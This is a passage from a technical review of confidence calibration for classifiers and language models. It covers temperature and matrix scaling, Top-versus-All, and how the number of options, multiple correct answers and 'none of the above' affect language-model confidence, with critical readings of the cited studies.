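How the options are chosen also matters. Suppose A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an examiner shortens the list to the right answer and the most probable wrong one. If the list reads "A or C", the answer must be C, because the list would read "A or B" if either A or B were right. A model that still favours A by 5 to 2 is badly wrong, and temperature scaling can't change which option it favours. If the examiner instead picks the wrong option at random, odds of 5 to 2 remain correct.

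Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit T resemble those the model will be used on later. Changing K usually changes the difficulty of the questions too, which makes that assumption less likely to hold. Reusing the old T can still work. The vision-language models that Tu and colleagues tested kept most of its benefit when the labels became broader or narrower. The safest course is to refit T on some labelled questions with the new number of options and check whether it changes.

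### Errors that one number leaves behind

Temperature scaling uses the same temperature, T, for every class. If a network is overconfident when it picks "cat" and underconfident when it picks "truck", any T that helps with one makes the other worse. Confidence calibration pools the two classes, so the best compromise can meet that standard while the network remains overconfident on "cat" and underconfident on "truck".

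Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) found this in a wide ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Their paper, *Beyond temperature scaling*, compared temperature scaling with their own method, Dirichlet calibration, which can treat each class differently.

| Correction | Confidence ECE | Class-wise ECE, total over ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.048 |
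| Dirichlet calibration | 0.008 | 0.029 |

(The paper's formula averages the class-wise error over the classes, but its figures must be totals. It reports 0.42 for one network with 100 classes, where the average can't exceed 0.02.)

Temperature scaling removed more than 80% of the confidence error but only half of the class-wise error. The probabilities for one class remained systematically too low. Because probabilities sum to 1, those for at least one other class must have been too high on average. At the 1% level, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the temperature-scaled network was confidence calibrated, but it firmly rejected class-wise calibration.

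On CIFAR-10, Dirichlet calibration left the wide ResNet with 38% less class-wise error than temperature scaling did, but this network is a favourable example. For four others, the difference ranged from 9% less error to 2% more, and only the old LeNet improved more, by 66%. With 100 classes, the wide ResNet's improvement shrank to 3%.

### Fitting more numbers

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and additive constant, so it fits 2K parameters for K classes. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a K × K matrix and then adds K constants, for a total of K(K + 1) parameters, so the logit of one class can affect the probability of any other. Dirichlet calibration has the same number of parameters and works in nearly the same way, but it starts from log probabilities, so it also suits classifiers that have no logits. On photographs of house numbers, one entry in Kull and colleagues'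 matrix raised the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 had a high probability, and the network then confused the two classes 26 fewer times.

With many classes, a matrix has far too many parameters to estimate from the labelled examples. Guo and colleagues fitted their corrections on 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the ECE after each correction, with the number of fitted parameters in brackets.

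| Correction | ResNet 110, 10 classes | ResNet 110, 100 classes | ResNet 152, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Temperature | 0.8% (1) | 1.3% (1) | 1.9% (1) |
| Vector | 0.9% (20) | 1.3% (200) | 2.2% (2,000) |
| Matrix | 1.0% (110) | 25.5% (10,100) | did not converge (1,001,000) |

Matrix scaling left the network with 100 classes worse calibrated than it was without any correction. Vector scaling did little harm, but it mostly learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which is what temperature scaling does. Guo and colleagues concluded that a correction with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small set of examples, even with a penalty on large values.

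Kull and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic. They penalised the added constants and the off-diagonal entries of the matrix, which let one class affect another, and left each class's own multiplier unpenalised. With that penalty, matrix scaling did about as well as temperature scaling or better on 100 classes, depending on the network and the measure. A simpler penalty on all the entries worked well for Dirichlet calibration with 10 classes but failed with 100, where it left the wide ResNet with a confidence ECE of 0.135, compared with 0.015 after temperature scaling.

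Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, adapt the penalty to the number of classes. Their method first applies temperature scaling, so that the same penalty suits models with high or low confidence. It then fits a matrix, starting from the identity matrix, which makes no further change, and penalizes each departure from it. With K classes and n labelled examples, the penalty weight is K/n for the constants and for each class's own multiplier, and K(K − 1)/n for the off-diagonal entries.

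With 5,000 examples, the penalty weight on the off-diagonal entries is 0.018 for 10 classes and 1.98 for 100, or 110 times as large. When data are scarce, the penalty keeps the matrix close to its starting point, so the result is almost plain temperature scaling. The matrix can move further from that point as the number of examples grows.

They tested the method on 65 tabular datasets with seven kinds of model and three splits of each dataset, 1,365 experiments in all.

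| Correction | Average change in log loss |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.015 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.064 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.009 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.017 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.021 |

Only structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin, and it had the best average rank both on datasets with few classes and on those with many. The Dirichlet figure comes from a single default penalty, although Kull and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset.

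On images, temperature scaling still accounted for most of the improvement. For a wide ResNet with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the log loss by 0.858 and structured matrix scaling cut it by 0.869, while matrix scaling with no penalty raised it by more than 25. The researchers didn't try a matrix on ImageNet because it would have needed over a million parameters. These scores cover the whole list of probabilities, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in the top answer's confidence.

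Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which can be too few even for two classes. Berta and colleagues analyze a simple case where each class's inputs follow a normal distribution and the classifier is a logistic regression. If the two classes' logits have different variances, the exact correction includes the square of the logit, but temperature scaling can only multiply the logit by a constant. On 104 two-class datasets, a three-parameter correction with a squared term reduced log loss by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.014 for temperature scaling.

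### When classes overlap

Some inputs could belong to either of two classes, and no classifier can tell which. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling can fail badly on such inputs when there are many classes.

Suppose classes A and B overlap, and an input in the overlap belongs to each half the time. A network that fits its training data exactly has learned the label of every training example in this region, some A and some B. A new input close to an A example gets a high logit for A, but its logit for B is no higher than its logits for the irrelevant classes, because the example's label doesn't distinguish B from them.

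The right probabilities are 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B. Raising the temperature increases B's probability, but it increases the probability of every irrelevant class equally, so B can never get more than 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, that limit is 0.001. With two classes, it is 1/2, so the problem disappears for inputs in the overlap.

The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss that comes from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If a share 1 − α of each overlapping class's examples falls in the overlap, then even with the best possible temperature

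average error ≥ a constant × (1 − α − 1/K) × ln K

Chidambaram and Ge let the analyst choose the temperature T knowing the true probabilities, so more calibration data would not help. The limit grows with class overlap and with the logarithm of the number of classes. If the classes barely overlap, α is close to 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

"On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps" describes the best temperature as asymptotically no better than random, but this refers only to how fast the error grows with the number of classes, K. Suppose classes A and B overlap completely and the model favors A over every other class by the same margin. The best temperature then has an error of ½ ln(K − 1), compared with ln(K/2) for giving every class a probability of 1/K. With 1,000 classes, these errors are 3.5 and 6.2. The best temperature also sets the confidence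 in A to exactly 0.5, and A is right half the time, so the model is perfectly confidence calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But temperature scaling can't move the other half of the probability to B, where it belongs, and nearly all of it goes to the 998 irrelevant classes.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- At every training example, the logit of the labelled class leads each of the others by more than ln K. This amounts to a confidence above one half on every training label, including labels that were a matter of chance.
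- The other classes' logits at that example differ from one another by no more than a constant, however large K is.
- The labelled class's logit hardly changes in a small neighbourhood around many of the training examples.
- The classes are roughly equal in size, a fixed share of them overlap with a few others, and there are many classes and far more examples than classes.

The assumption about the other classes' logits is probably the least likely to hold in real networks. A network trained on many cats and dogs usually gives "dog" a higher logit than "lorry" for a picture of a cat, so raising the temperature can shift more probability to "dog" than to "lorry". The theorem may also not apply well to large language models, which typically see most of their training text only once or a few times and don't learn every label in it. It also covers only temperature scaling. Matrix scaling could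 learn to raise B's logit whenever A's is high, given enough examples.

Chidambaram and Ge's remedy is to train the network with Mixup, a method others had introduced that blends training examples. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. These blended targets stop the network from being certain everywhere near a training example. For a version of Mixup that blends more than two examples at a time, they proved that the error stays below a constant however much the classes overlap, provided that classes that don't overlap are well separated.

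Their experiments are much less convincing than the proof. In one, a network learned to tell apart two clouds of points in 300 dimensions, which the researchers moved closer together. The distance between the clouds determines the best achievable accuracies in the table.

| Best achievable accuracy | ECE, temperature | ECE, Mixup | Log loss, temperature | Log loss, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
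| 67% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.73 | 0.75 |
| 53% | 0.47 | 0.19 | 4.30 | 0.82 |

Temperature scaling appears to collapse as the clouds merge because the fitting went wrong. A very large T makes the model give each class 50% every time, which yields a log loss of only 0.69. A properly fitted temperature could hardly do much worse than that, yet the log losses here are 3.73 and 4.30.

The image experiments have the same problem. To create overlap, the researchers paired up the classes and switched 25% or 50% of the training labels to the partner class. On CIFAR-10, the log loss after temperature scaling rose from 2.0 with no labels switched to 3.2 at 25% and 6.0 at 50%. Giving all ten classes equal probabilities would score 2.3. On CIFAR-100, the loss was 5.5 even with no labels switched, compared with 4.6 for equal probabilities.

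Chidambaram and Ge followed the original implementation of temperature scaling by Guo and colleagues. Berta and colleagues later found that it did not always find the best temperature, and its developers have since fixed it. That fault probably explains these results, so they can't show how well temperature scaling works under overlap or how much better Mixup is.

### Correcting only the chance that the answer is right

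Another approach gives up on the full list of probabilities and corrects only the confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* starts from four problems with the usual methods:

- When the model's answer is wrong, the log loss rewards a higher probability for the right class and lowers the confidence in the wrong one only indirectly.
- Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration overfit when there are many classes.
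- Correcting each class as a separate yes/no problem leaves very few positive examples per class.
- Those separate corrections can change which class comes out on top, and so can reduce accuracy.

The paper's solution, called Top-versus-All, turns the whole task into the single yes/no problem that tests confidence calibration:

1. For each labelled example, record the classifier's confidence and whether its answer was right (1) or wrong (0).
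2. Fit any two-class correction that maps the confidence to the chance of a 1.
3. In use, let the classifier choose its answer first, then correct the confidence in that answer.

With 25,000 ImageNet images and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the correction learns from 20,000 correct predictions and 5,000 incorrect ones, instead of 25 positive examples per class. In most cases the correction also can't change the answer, because the classifier has already chosen it. Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration can, because they still alter the logits of different classes by different amounts. For these two, the paper adds a penalty that pulls each class's multiplier towards 1.

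Top-versus-All also changes how temperature scaling finds T. If an answer with confidence s is wrong, the new loss is −ln(1 − s), which depends only on the confidence. The ordinary log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right option, and it splits into two parts:

−ln p = −ln(1 − s) − ln(p ÷ (1 − s))

If a model gives 0.9 to a wrong option and 0.02 to the right one, the ordinary loss is 3.91. Of this, 2.30 comes from being too sure of the wrong answer and 1.61 from how the model divided the remaining 0.1 among the other options. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one T to both parts, while Top-versus-All drops the second. With two options the second part is always zero, so the two methods find the same T.

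The paper argues that for wrong answers with confidence above 0.5, the new loss always pushes T up more strongly than the ordinary loss. This isn't always true. With logits of 5 for the chosen option, 2 for another and −10 for the right one, the ordinary loss falls about five times as fast as the new one when T rises from 1. The argument holds when the right option is a close runner-up, because the second part of the ordinary loss then favours a lower T and works against the first.

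The measured gains tend to grow with the number of classes. The table shows ECE as a percentage for temperature scaling and histogram binning. "TvA" marks the Top-versus-All versions, and MNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset and model | Classes | No correction | Temperature | Temperature, TvA | Binning by class | Binning, TvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, T5 | 3 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
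| CIFAR-10, convolutional networks | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 100 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 1,000 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/16 | 10,450 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

Top-versus-All made almost no difference to temperature scaling with 3 or 10 classes, but cut the error by roughly a quarter to a third with 100 or more. With binning, it cut the error by 59% to 98%. The models and data differ from row to row, so the trend can't be attributed to the number of classes alone, but the comparison within each row is fair.

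With 10,450 classes, ordinary temperature scaling made the network's ECE worse than no correction. A plausible reason is that the temperature that best divides probability among thousands of unlikely classes is a poor choice for the top class. Top-versus-All made the increase in ECE smaller but did not eliminate it, so a single temperature was the wrong form of correction here, even for confidence.

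These figures may understate the advantage of binning. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, point out that ECE can underestimate the error of any method with continuous output, however many examples there are, because errors cancel inside the bins used to compute it. Histogram binning produces only one value per bin, so analysts can measure its error directly. But it also gives many answers exactly the same confidence. For ranking answers from most to least reliable, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* recommends temperature scaling or another method that ranks well.

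Top-versus-All also ignores which class the model picked. It would correct nothing in Gupta and Ramdas's example of two diseases, where the errors for the two diagnoses cancel. According to the Top-versus-All paper, the method is unlikely to improve class-wise calibration, but one reliable confidence is enough for tasks such as deciding which answers to send to a person.

Binning only the confidence in a model's answer also loses usable probabilities for the other options. Suppose a model gives three options 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and binning lowers the confidence in its answer to 0.40. The three probabilities now sum to 0.80 instead of 1. Scaling up the other two to fill the gap gives them 0.525 and 0.075, which makes the second option more probable than the model's answer.

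Patel and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps a probability for every class. They still treat each class as a yes/no problem, but they pool the examples from all the classes, or from classes of similar size, and fit one shared correction. With 1,000 labelled images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the pool holds a million yes/no cases, 1,000 of them positive. A separate correction for each class would have about one positive example. They also choose bin edges that preserve the most information about the right label, which limits the loss of accuracy.

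Sharing one correction across a pool of classes assumes that a given probability needs the same adjustment for every class, so it can't fix errors that differ between them. For ResNets on ImageNet, this approach reached an ECE of 1.1%, compared with 0.6% for binning with Top-versus-All. The corrected probabilities also don't sum to 1, and the original software ran out of memory with 10,450 classes.

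## Language models choosing from a list of options

A language model can answer the same question with two options or eight without retraining, so researchers can add wrong answers while keeping the question and the model the same. This is hard to do with a trained classifier. Two studies have tested language models this way. One reports that longer lists distort confidence, and the other reports that they mostly improve calibration.

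### The same questions with two to eight options

In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 927 questions from QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each. They also made versions with six, four and two options, and each longer list contained every option from the shorter ones. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of the option it chose.

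| Accuracy with | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 91.9% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| 4 options | 86.3% | 75.8% | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| 6 options | 76.4% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 72.1% |
| 8 options | 73.2% | 57.8% | 69.4% | 66.8% |

Xu and colleagues then plotted confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The models were most confident in their right answers when they had two options, and most confident in their wrong answers when they had eight. They call this pattern, in which models choosing from long lists are underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong, confidence distortion.

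Judging confidence separately on right and wrong answers departs from the usual meaning of "overconfident" and "underconfident". Even a calibrated model gets 30% of its answers at confidence 0.7 wrong, so under this split any model that is ever unsure looks overconfident on its errors and underconfident on its correct answers.

Even the change between two and eight options can occur in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose the model gives its top option a probability of 0.8 on half of the eight-option questions and 0.6 on the other half. It splits the remaining probability evenly among the other seven options, and these probabilities are all correct. Suppose we then shorten each list to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and the model rescales its probabilities for the two remaining options.

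| | 2 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 70% |
| Average confidence when right | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Average confidence overall | 0.83 | 0.70 |

As the number of options rises from two to eight, confidence falls on right answers and rises on wrong ones, but it still matches accuracy at every number of options. With eight options, the answer to which the model gives the highest probability is always listed, so every error has a confidence of 0.6 or 0.8. With two options, that answer is usually not listed when it is wrong. The model then chooses between two options it rates as equally unlikely, so most of its errors have a confidence of 0.5.

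The models also get different questions wrong when the list is longer. On average, the three models got about 94 of the 927 questions wrong with two options and about 308 with eight. More than two-thirds of the errors with eight options must therefore be on questions that the same model got right with two. Testing whether longer lists make a model more confident in its mistakes would require comparing the same questions across list lengths.

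Xu and colleagues don't report ECE, a Brier score or average confidence for any list length, so their results can't show whether calibration improved or worsened as the list grew. Lower confidence with more options may be correct, since accuracy fell by 23 points.

One of their examples does suggest a real fault. Asked what a vehicle causes, LLaMA-3-8B correctly picked "air pollution" from four options. With eight options it picked "negative feedback", which had also been among the original four. If the new options had only diluted the probabilities, "air pollution" would still have ranked above "negative feedback". But "air pollution" had also moved from second place to last and "negative feedback" from last to first, so the switch may be due more to the options' positions than to the length of the list.

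### Splitting a long list into short ones

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Self-Ensemble, replaces one long list with many short ones:

1. Split the K options at random into groups of m.
2. Put the question to the model once for each group, and record the probability of every option within its group.
3. Repeat this with new random splits, average the probabilities for each option, and pick the option with the highest average.

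To save time, the software packs all the groups into one prompt. It renumbers text positions as if each group came directly after the question, and it stops the model from using one group's text while answering another. Without this restriction, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on QASC was 19% instead of 81%.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions.

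| Dataset | Options (K) | Group size (m) | Random splits | Full list | Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 8 | 4 | 20 | 66.8% | 74.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 6 | 3 | 6 | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| MMLU-Pro biology | 10 | 5 | 40 | 57.6% | 62.3% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no labelled examples. Vector scaling, which does need them, raised each model's average accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. On QASC, Self-Ensemble recovered about half of the accuracy the models had lost when the number of options rose from four to eight. It can't be expected to recover all of it, because half of its groups leave out the right answer, which a real four-option question always includes.

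If a model's odds between two options never depended on the rest of the list, its favourite on the full list would also have the highest average over all possible groups, and grouping couldn't change the answer. The gains therefore imply that these models' scores depend on the list's length, its order or the letters attached to the options. Random splits vary all three, and Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with shuffling the full list 20 times and averaging the results, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from shorter lists.

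Self-Ensemble also raised confidence on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. Part of the rise comes from having fewer options in each group, which increases the right option's probability even when the evidence is unchanged. If the right option's logit is 3 higher than those of seven equally scored other options, its probability is 0.74 on the full list and 0.87 in a group of four.

The averages also don't sum to 1. Each split of eight options into groups of four produces two groups. If the probabilities in each group sum to 1, the eight averages sum to 2, or K/m in general. The probabilities in a group without the right answer must still sum to 1, so in this example each of its four options gets 0.25. Dividing every average by 2 makes the total 1, but it also lowers the right option's probability to 0.44, far below the 0.74 it had on the full list.

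Xu and colleagues describe a plain average with no such rescaling. Their example asks for the capital of the United States, and in a group of two options the model gives Los Angeles 0.1 and Miami 0.05. The rest of the probability presumably went to tokens that don't name an option. In that case the averages would sum to less than K/m, but they still need not sum to 1. Self-Ensemble seems to be a good way to choose an answer, but anyone who wants to use its averages as probabilities should first calibrate them on labelled questions.

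### Scoring each option separately

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested models without showing them the list of options. Their test, BEAR, turns each option into a complete statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They add up the logarithms of each statement's token probabilities, then apply a softmax to these totals to get a probability for every option. Adding an option therefore can't change the totals for the others.

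For 14 kinds of fact, BEAR has 60 possible answers to every question. Kissling and colleagues drew smaller sets from these 60, always including the right answer, and repeated each draw three times. They measured calibration error for the top answer only, using 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

Calibration error generally fell as the number of options grew. The effect was clearest in ordinary text-generating models with fewer than a billion parameters, whose confidence fell faster than their accuracy. In larger models and in masked models, which learn to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, the effect was weaker and the error levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

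Qwen3.5-4B and BERT, a masked model from 2018, were exceptions on short lists. The first few extra options reduced their accuracy faster than their confidence, so calibration error rose before it fell. A single overrated option would produce the same rise and fall, but not the levelling off. The levelling off may come from larger errors in the top score on longer lists, which would offset the dilution.

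Kissling and colleagues checked this result on FACTOR, a test in which each question has four possible continuations of a text. Ten older models averaged a calibration error of 0.475 on FACTOR, compared with 0.213 on BEAR, where most questions have more options. The researchers attribute most of this difference to FACTOR's shorter lists of options. When they cut BEAR to five options, models with similar accuracy had similar errors on the two tests. For example, GPT-2 Large got 49.0% right on BEAR with an error of 0.33, and OPT-6.7B got 49.3% right on FACTOR with an error of 0.323.

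This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment within BEAR, because it matches different models on different questions. The newer models in the same study don't fit the pattern. On FACTOR, Qwen3.5-4B got 53.9% right with an error of 0.243, and Qwen3.5-2B got 45.9% right with an error of 0.189.

The direction of the error also seems to have reversed, from severe overconfidence in OPT-6.7B to severe underconfidence in Qwen3.5-9B, even though both models chose from four options. Qwen3.5-9B got 59.0% of the FACTOR questions right with an error of 0.284. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 31%, barely above the 25% minimum for four options. That would produce almost exactly its Brier score of 0.325. OPT-6.7B's figures fit an average confidence of about 82%.

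The way researchers combine token scores may explain part of this. Summing the log probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence produces large differences between options and therefore high confidence. Averaging them per token shrinks those differences, as a high temperature does. With averaging, OPT-1.3B's confidence never rose above 0.5 on BEAR. Kissling and colleagues also found that averaging on FACTOR splits the probability almost evenly among the options. The Qwen3.5 figures look similar, although the paper describes using sums there.

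The same choice affects a correction they recommend, using the top option's lead over the runner-up as the confidence. If the best two options score 0.6 and 0.3, the confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The correction always lowers confidence, so it helps overconfident models. On BEAR it reduced Gemma-7B's calibration error from 0.077 to 0.046, but on FACTOR it nearly doubled Qwen3.5-9B's, from 0.284 to 0.544.

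### How both findings can hold

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Xu and colleagues measured confidence separately for right and wrong answers, while Kissling and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy over all answers. Their findings could both be true of the same model. Suppose that adding options lowers the model's accuracy from 70% to 60%, lowers its confidence on right answers from 0.95 to 0.72, and raises its confidence on wrong ones from 0.70 to 0.72. Its average confidence then drops from 0.875 to 0.72, and its overconfidence shrinks from 17.5 points to 12.

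The experiments also differ in ways that could produce a real disagreement. Xu and colleagues put all the options into one prompt, where a new option can change the scores of the old ones, and tested at most eight options. Kissling and colleagues scored each option separately and tested up to 60. The exceptions in Kissling and colleagues' results occur on short lists, the only range Xu and colleagues tested. Scoring the same nested lists both ways and reporting overall calibration error would settle most of the disagreement.

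Neither study used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Results for larger commercial models mostly come from tests with a fixed or mixed number of options. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions with 4 to 10 options each. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of about 0.13 in biology, where it got 19% of questions wrong, and about 0.46 in law, where it got 61% wrong. These figures pool all list lengths, so they are mainly further evidence that difficulty strongly affects calibration.

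OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, released in 2026, has had a more relevant test. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) compared it with two similar models, Jev and Liquid AI's d1. On lists with one right answer, most of which had ten options, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, depending on the model and dataset. The experiment varied the number of correct options, not K, so it is still unknown whether the newest and largest models become more or less overconfident on longer lists.

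### Adding wrong answers to an open question

Giving a model a short list of options where it had none changes the task more than lengthening a list does, because the model now sees the right answer along with the distractors. Chhikara tested this with nine models on three sets of factual questions and asked the models to state their confidence. With four options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell almost to zero.

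Guessing could explain some of that improvement. If GPT-4o had known the same 35% of answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would have got 51% right. The other 22 points of improvement presumably came from recognising answers it couldn't produce unaided, or from ruling out wrong options. If stated confidence had stayed the same, guessing alone would have closed more than a third of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

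The largest relative gain in accuracy was 460%, which multiplies the score by 5.6. The model must have started below 18%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Guessing at random gets 25% on a four-option list, so a model that weak gains a lot just from being given options. Chhikara found that smaller models benefited most from the distractors but remained badly calibrated, while larger models were generally better calibrated to begin with.

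However, the list sometimes worsened the larger models' calibration on easier questions. This could happen if a model is already well calibrated on open questions and the list raises its accuracy without raising its confidence by the same amount. Questions about people remained a problem in both formats.

Stated confidence is also an imprecise way to detect such changes. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. A model that habitually answers "90%" will look better calibrated on any format that makes the questions easier.

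Accuracy rose in Chhikara's experiment because the models could see the right answer, so the result doesn't imply that more distractors reduce overconfidence. When Xu and colleagues went from four options to eight, the original four already included the right answer, so the added distractors could only make the question harder.

### When several answers are correct

Extra correct answers, by contrast, make a question easier. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* tested this with 12,000 open questions, such as "Name one person who received this award between these years". The researchers could make questions of the same kind with one, two, four or six correct answers, for example by widening the range of years. A model only had to name one.

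The results for Llama-3.1-70B depend heavily on where the confidence comes from. Each number in brackets is confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| | 1 correct answer | 6 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated probability | 94.8% (+46.8) | 92.3% (+30.6) |
| P(True) | 79.2% (+31.2) | 75.4% (+13.7) |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 77.6% (+29.6) | 71.0% (+9.3) |
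| Agreement between samples | 51.3% (+3.3) | 35.9% (−25.8) |

The first three measures started out far too high, so the drop in confidence and the rise in accuracy brought them closer to calibration. Agreement went from nearly calibrated to badly underconfident.

Agreement declines most because it counts a second correct answer as a disagreement. Suppose a model is asked to name a headache drug 20 times and gives acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and a wrong answer twice. It is right 90% of the time, but agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and by 6 points for the one with 8 billion, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them.

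To address this, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the probability of the most common one. On a mixture of questions with one to six correct answers, this method had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. The improvement is small, and AUROC measures ranking, not whether the summed probabilities match accuracy.

When a language model chooses from a list, more than one option may be correct. If two of ten options are correct, their true chances of being correct sum to 2, but a softmax makes the model's probabilities sum to 1. Class-wise calibration is then impossible, because at least one correct option must get a probability of 0.5 or less when its true chance is 1. Confidence calibration is still possible because it considers only the top answer, and it is better when the model puts most of the probability on one correct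 option. A model that gives one correct option 0.95 and the other almost nothing is nearly calibrated, while a model that gives each 0.5 is underconfident by 0.5.

The three models in Munot's study assigned very different probabilities to options that were all correct. In one question, the models had to select every passage needed to determine whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Two of the ten passages were needed, one with each player's date of birth. All three models assigned a probability above 0.90 to the passage about Rubin and below 0.10 to the one about Sharapova. Across three datasets on choosing software tools, finding evidence and identifying violations of human rights law, the average gap between the most and least probable correct options was 55 to 74 percentage points.

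Correct options can differ in relevance, so an uneven split isn't necessarily a fault. To rule out differences in relevance, Munot gave the models lists of five identical copies of one correct option, distinguished only by random labels. Each copy should have received 0.2. The gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for the other two models, which picked the first copy on the list in 76% to 98% of cases. Order apparently matters most when nothing else separates the options. On lists with a single right answer, moving it from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by at most 4 points.

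It is hard to select all the correct options with a fixed probability threshold, as the companies that sell these models suggest doing. The models ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of lists. But in 28% to 50% of those lists, at least one correct option got less than an equal share of the probability (an equal share was usually 0.1). The best threshold for each model and dataset was between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 in an example from Jev's documentation, and it selected exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option did worse in eight of nine comparisons.

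### When no option is correct

A list can also leave out the right answer. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to A, 10% to B, and the remaining 60% to answers that aren't listed. If it has to choose between A and B, a softmax over the two gives A 75%. That is correct if the examiner guarantees that one of them is right. Without that guarantee, A should have only 30%. Adding "none of the above" as a third option lets the model assign the other 60% to it, which lowers A from 75% to 30% and keeps the ratio of A to B at three to one.

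This drop is much larger than an ordinary distractor would usually cause, so counting "none of the above" as just one more option understates its effect. In practice, language models often make little use of it. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in tests of models that answer questions about videos. The models gave most of the probability to a plausible distractor and almost none to "none of the above". Removing the right answer barely reduced their confidence in the option they picked.

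One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected that the correct answer was missing only 25% of the time, the same as random guessing among four options. The rate ranged from 18% when "none of the above" was listed first to 30% when it was listed third, so its position mattered but didn't explain the failure.

Text models respond weakly too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) used MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, and made "none of the above" the right answer. A small GPT-4 model's confidence in its chosen letter fell by only about 0.03 on average. It fell in 54 of the 57 subjects, so the model did react, but the drop was far too small to warn a user that the usual right answer was missing.

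If a model must choose from a list and has no option for rejecting every answer, it can show that they are all wrong only by spreading its probability evenly. In Munot's tests on lists with no correct option, Jev and d1 always picked an answer, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87. All of that confidence was unwarranted, because accuracy on such lists can only be zero.

These tests are harsher than most real uses. In ordinary exams, "none of the above" is probably wrong more often than not, so a model that has learned this has some reason to give it a low probability. The right probability depends on how often the correct answer is missing from the list. Questions that always omit the correct answer can show that a model fails to detect the omission, but measuring calibration requires a mix of complete and incomplete lists in proportions that match the intended use.

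The probability a model gives "none of the above" can be useful even when it is much too low, as long as it rises when the right answer is missing. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) uses this probability to measure confidence. A model first produces several candidate answers, and the software then lists them with "none of the above" at the end. The model can select only a real candidate, and a low probability for "none of the above" counts as high confidence in the selection. In a variant, the software separately asks the model whether the selected answer is correct and subtracts the probability of "none of the above" from the probability of "yes". With 0.8 for "yes" and 0.3 for "none of the above", the score is 0.5. Such scores can rank answers by reliability, but they can be negative, so they would need further correction to serve as probabilities.

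## Yes/no questions and probabilities stated one claim at a time

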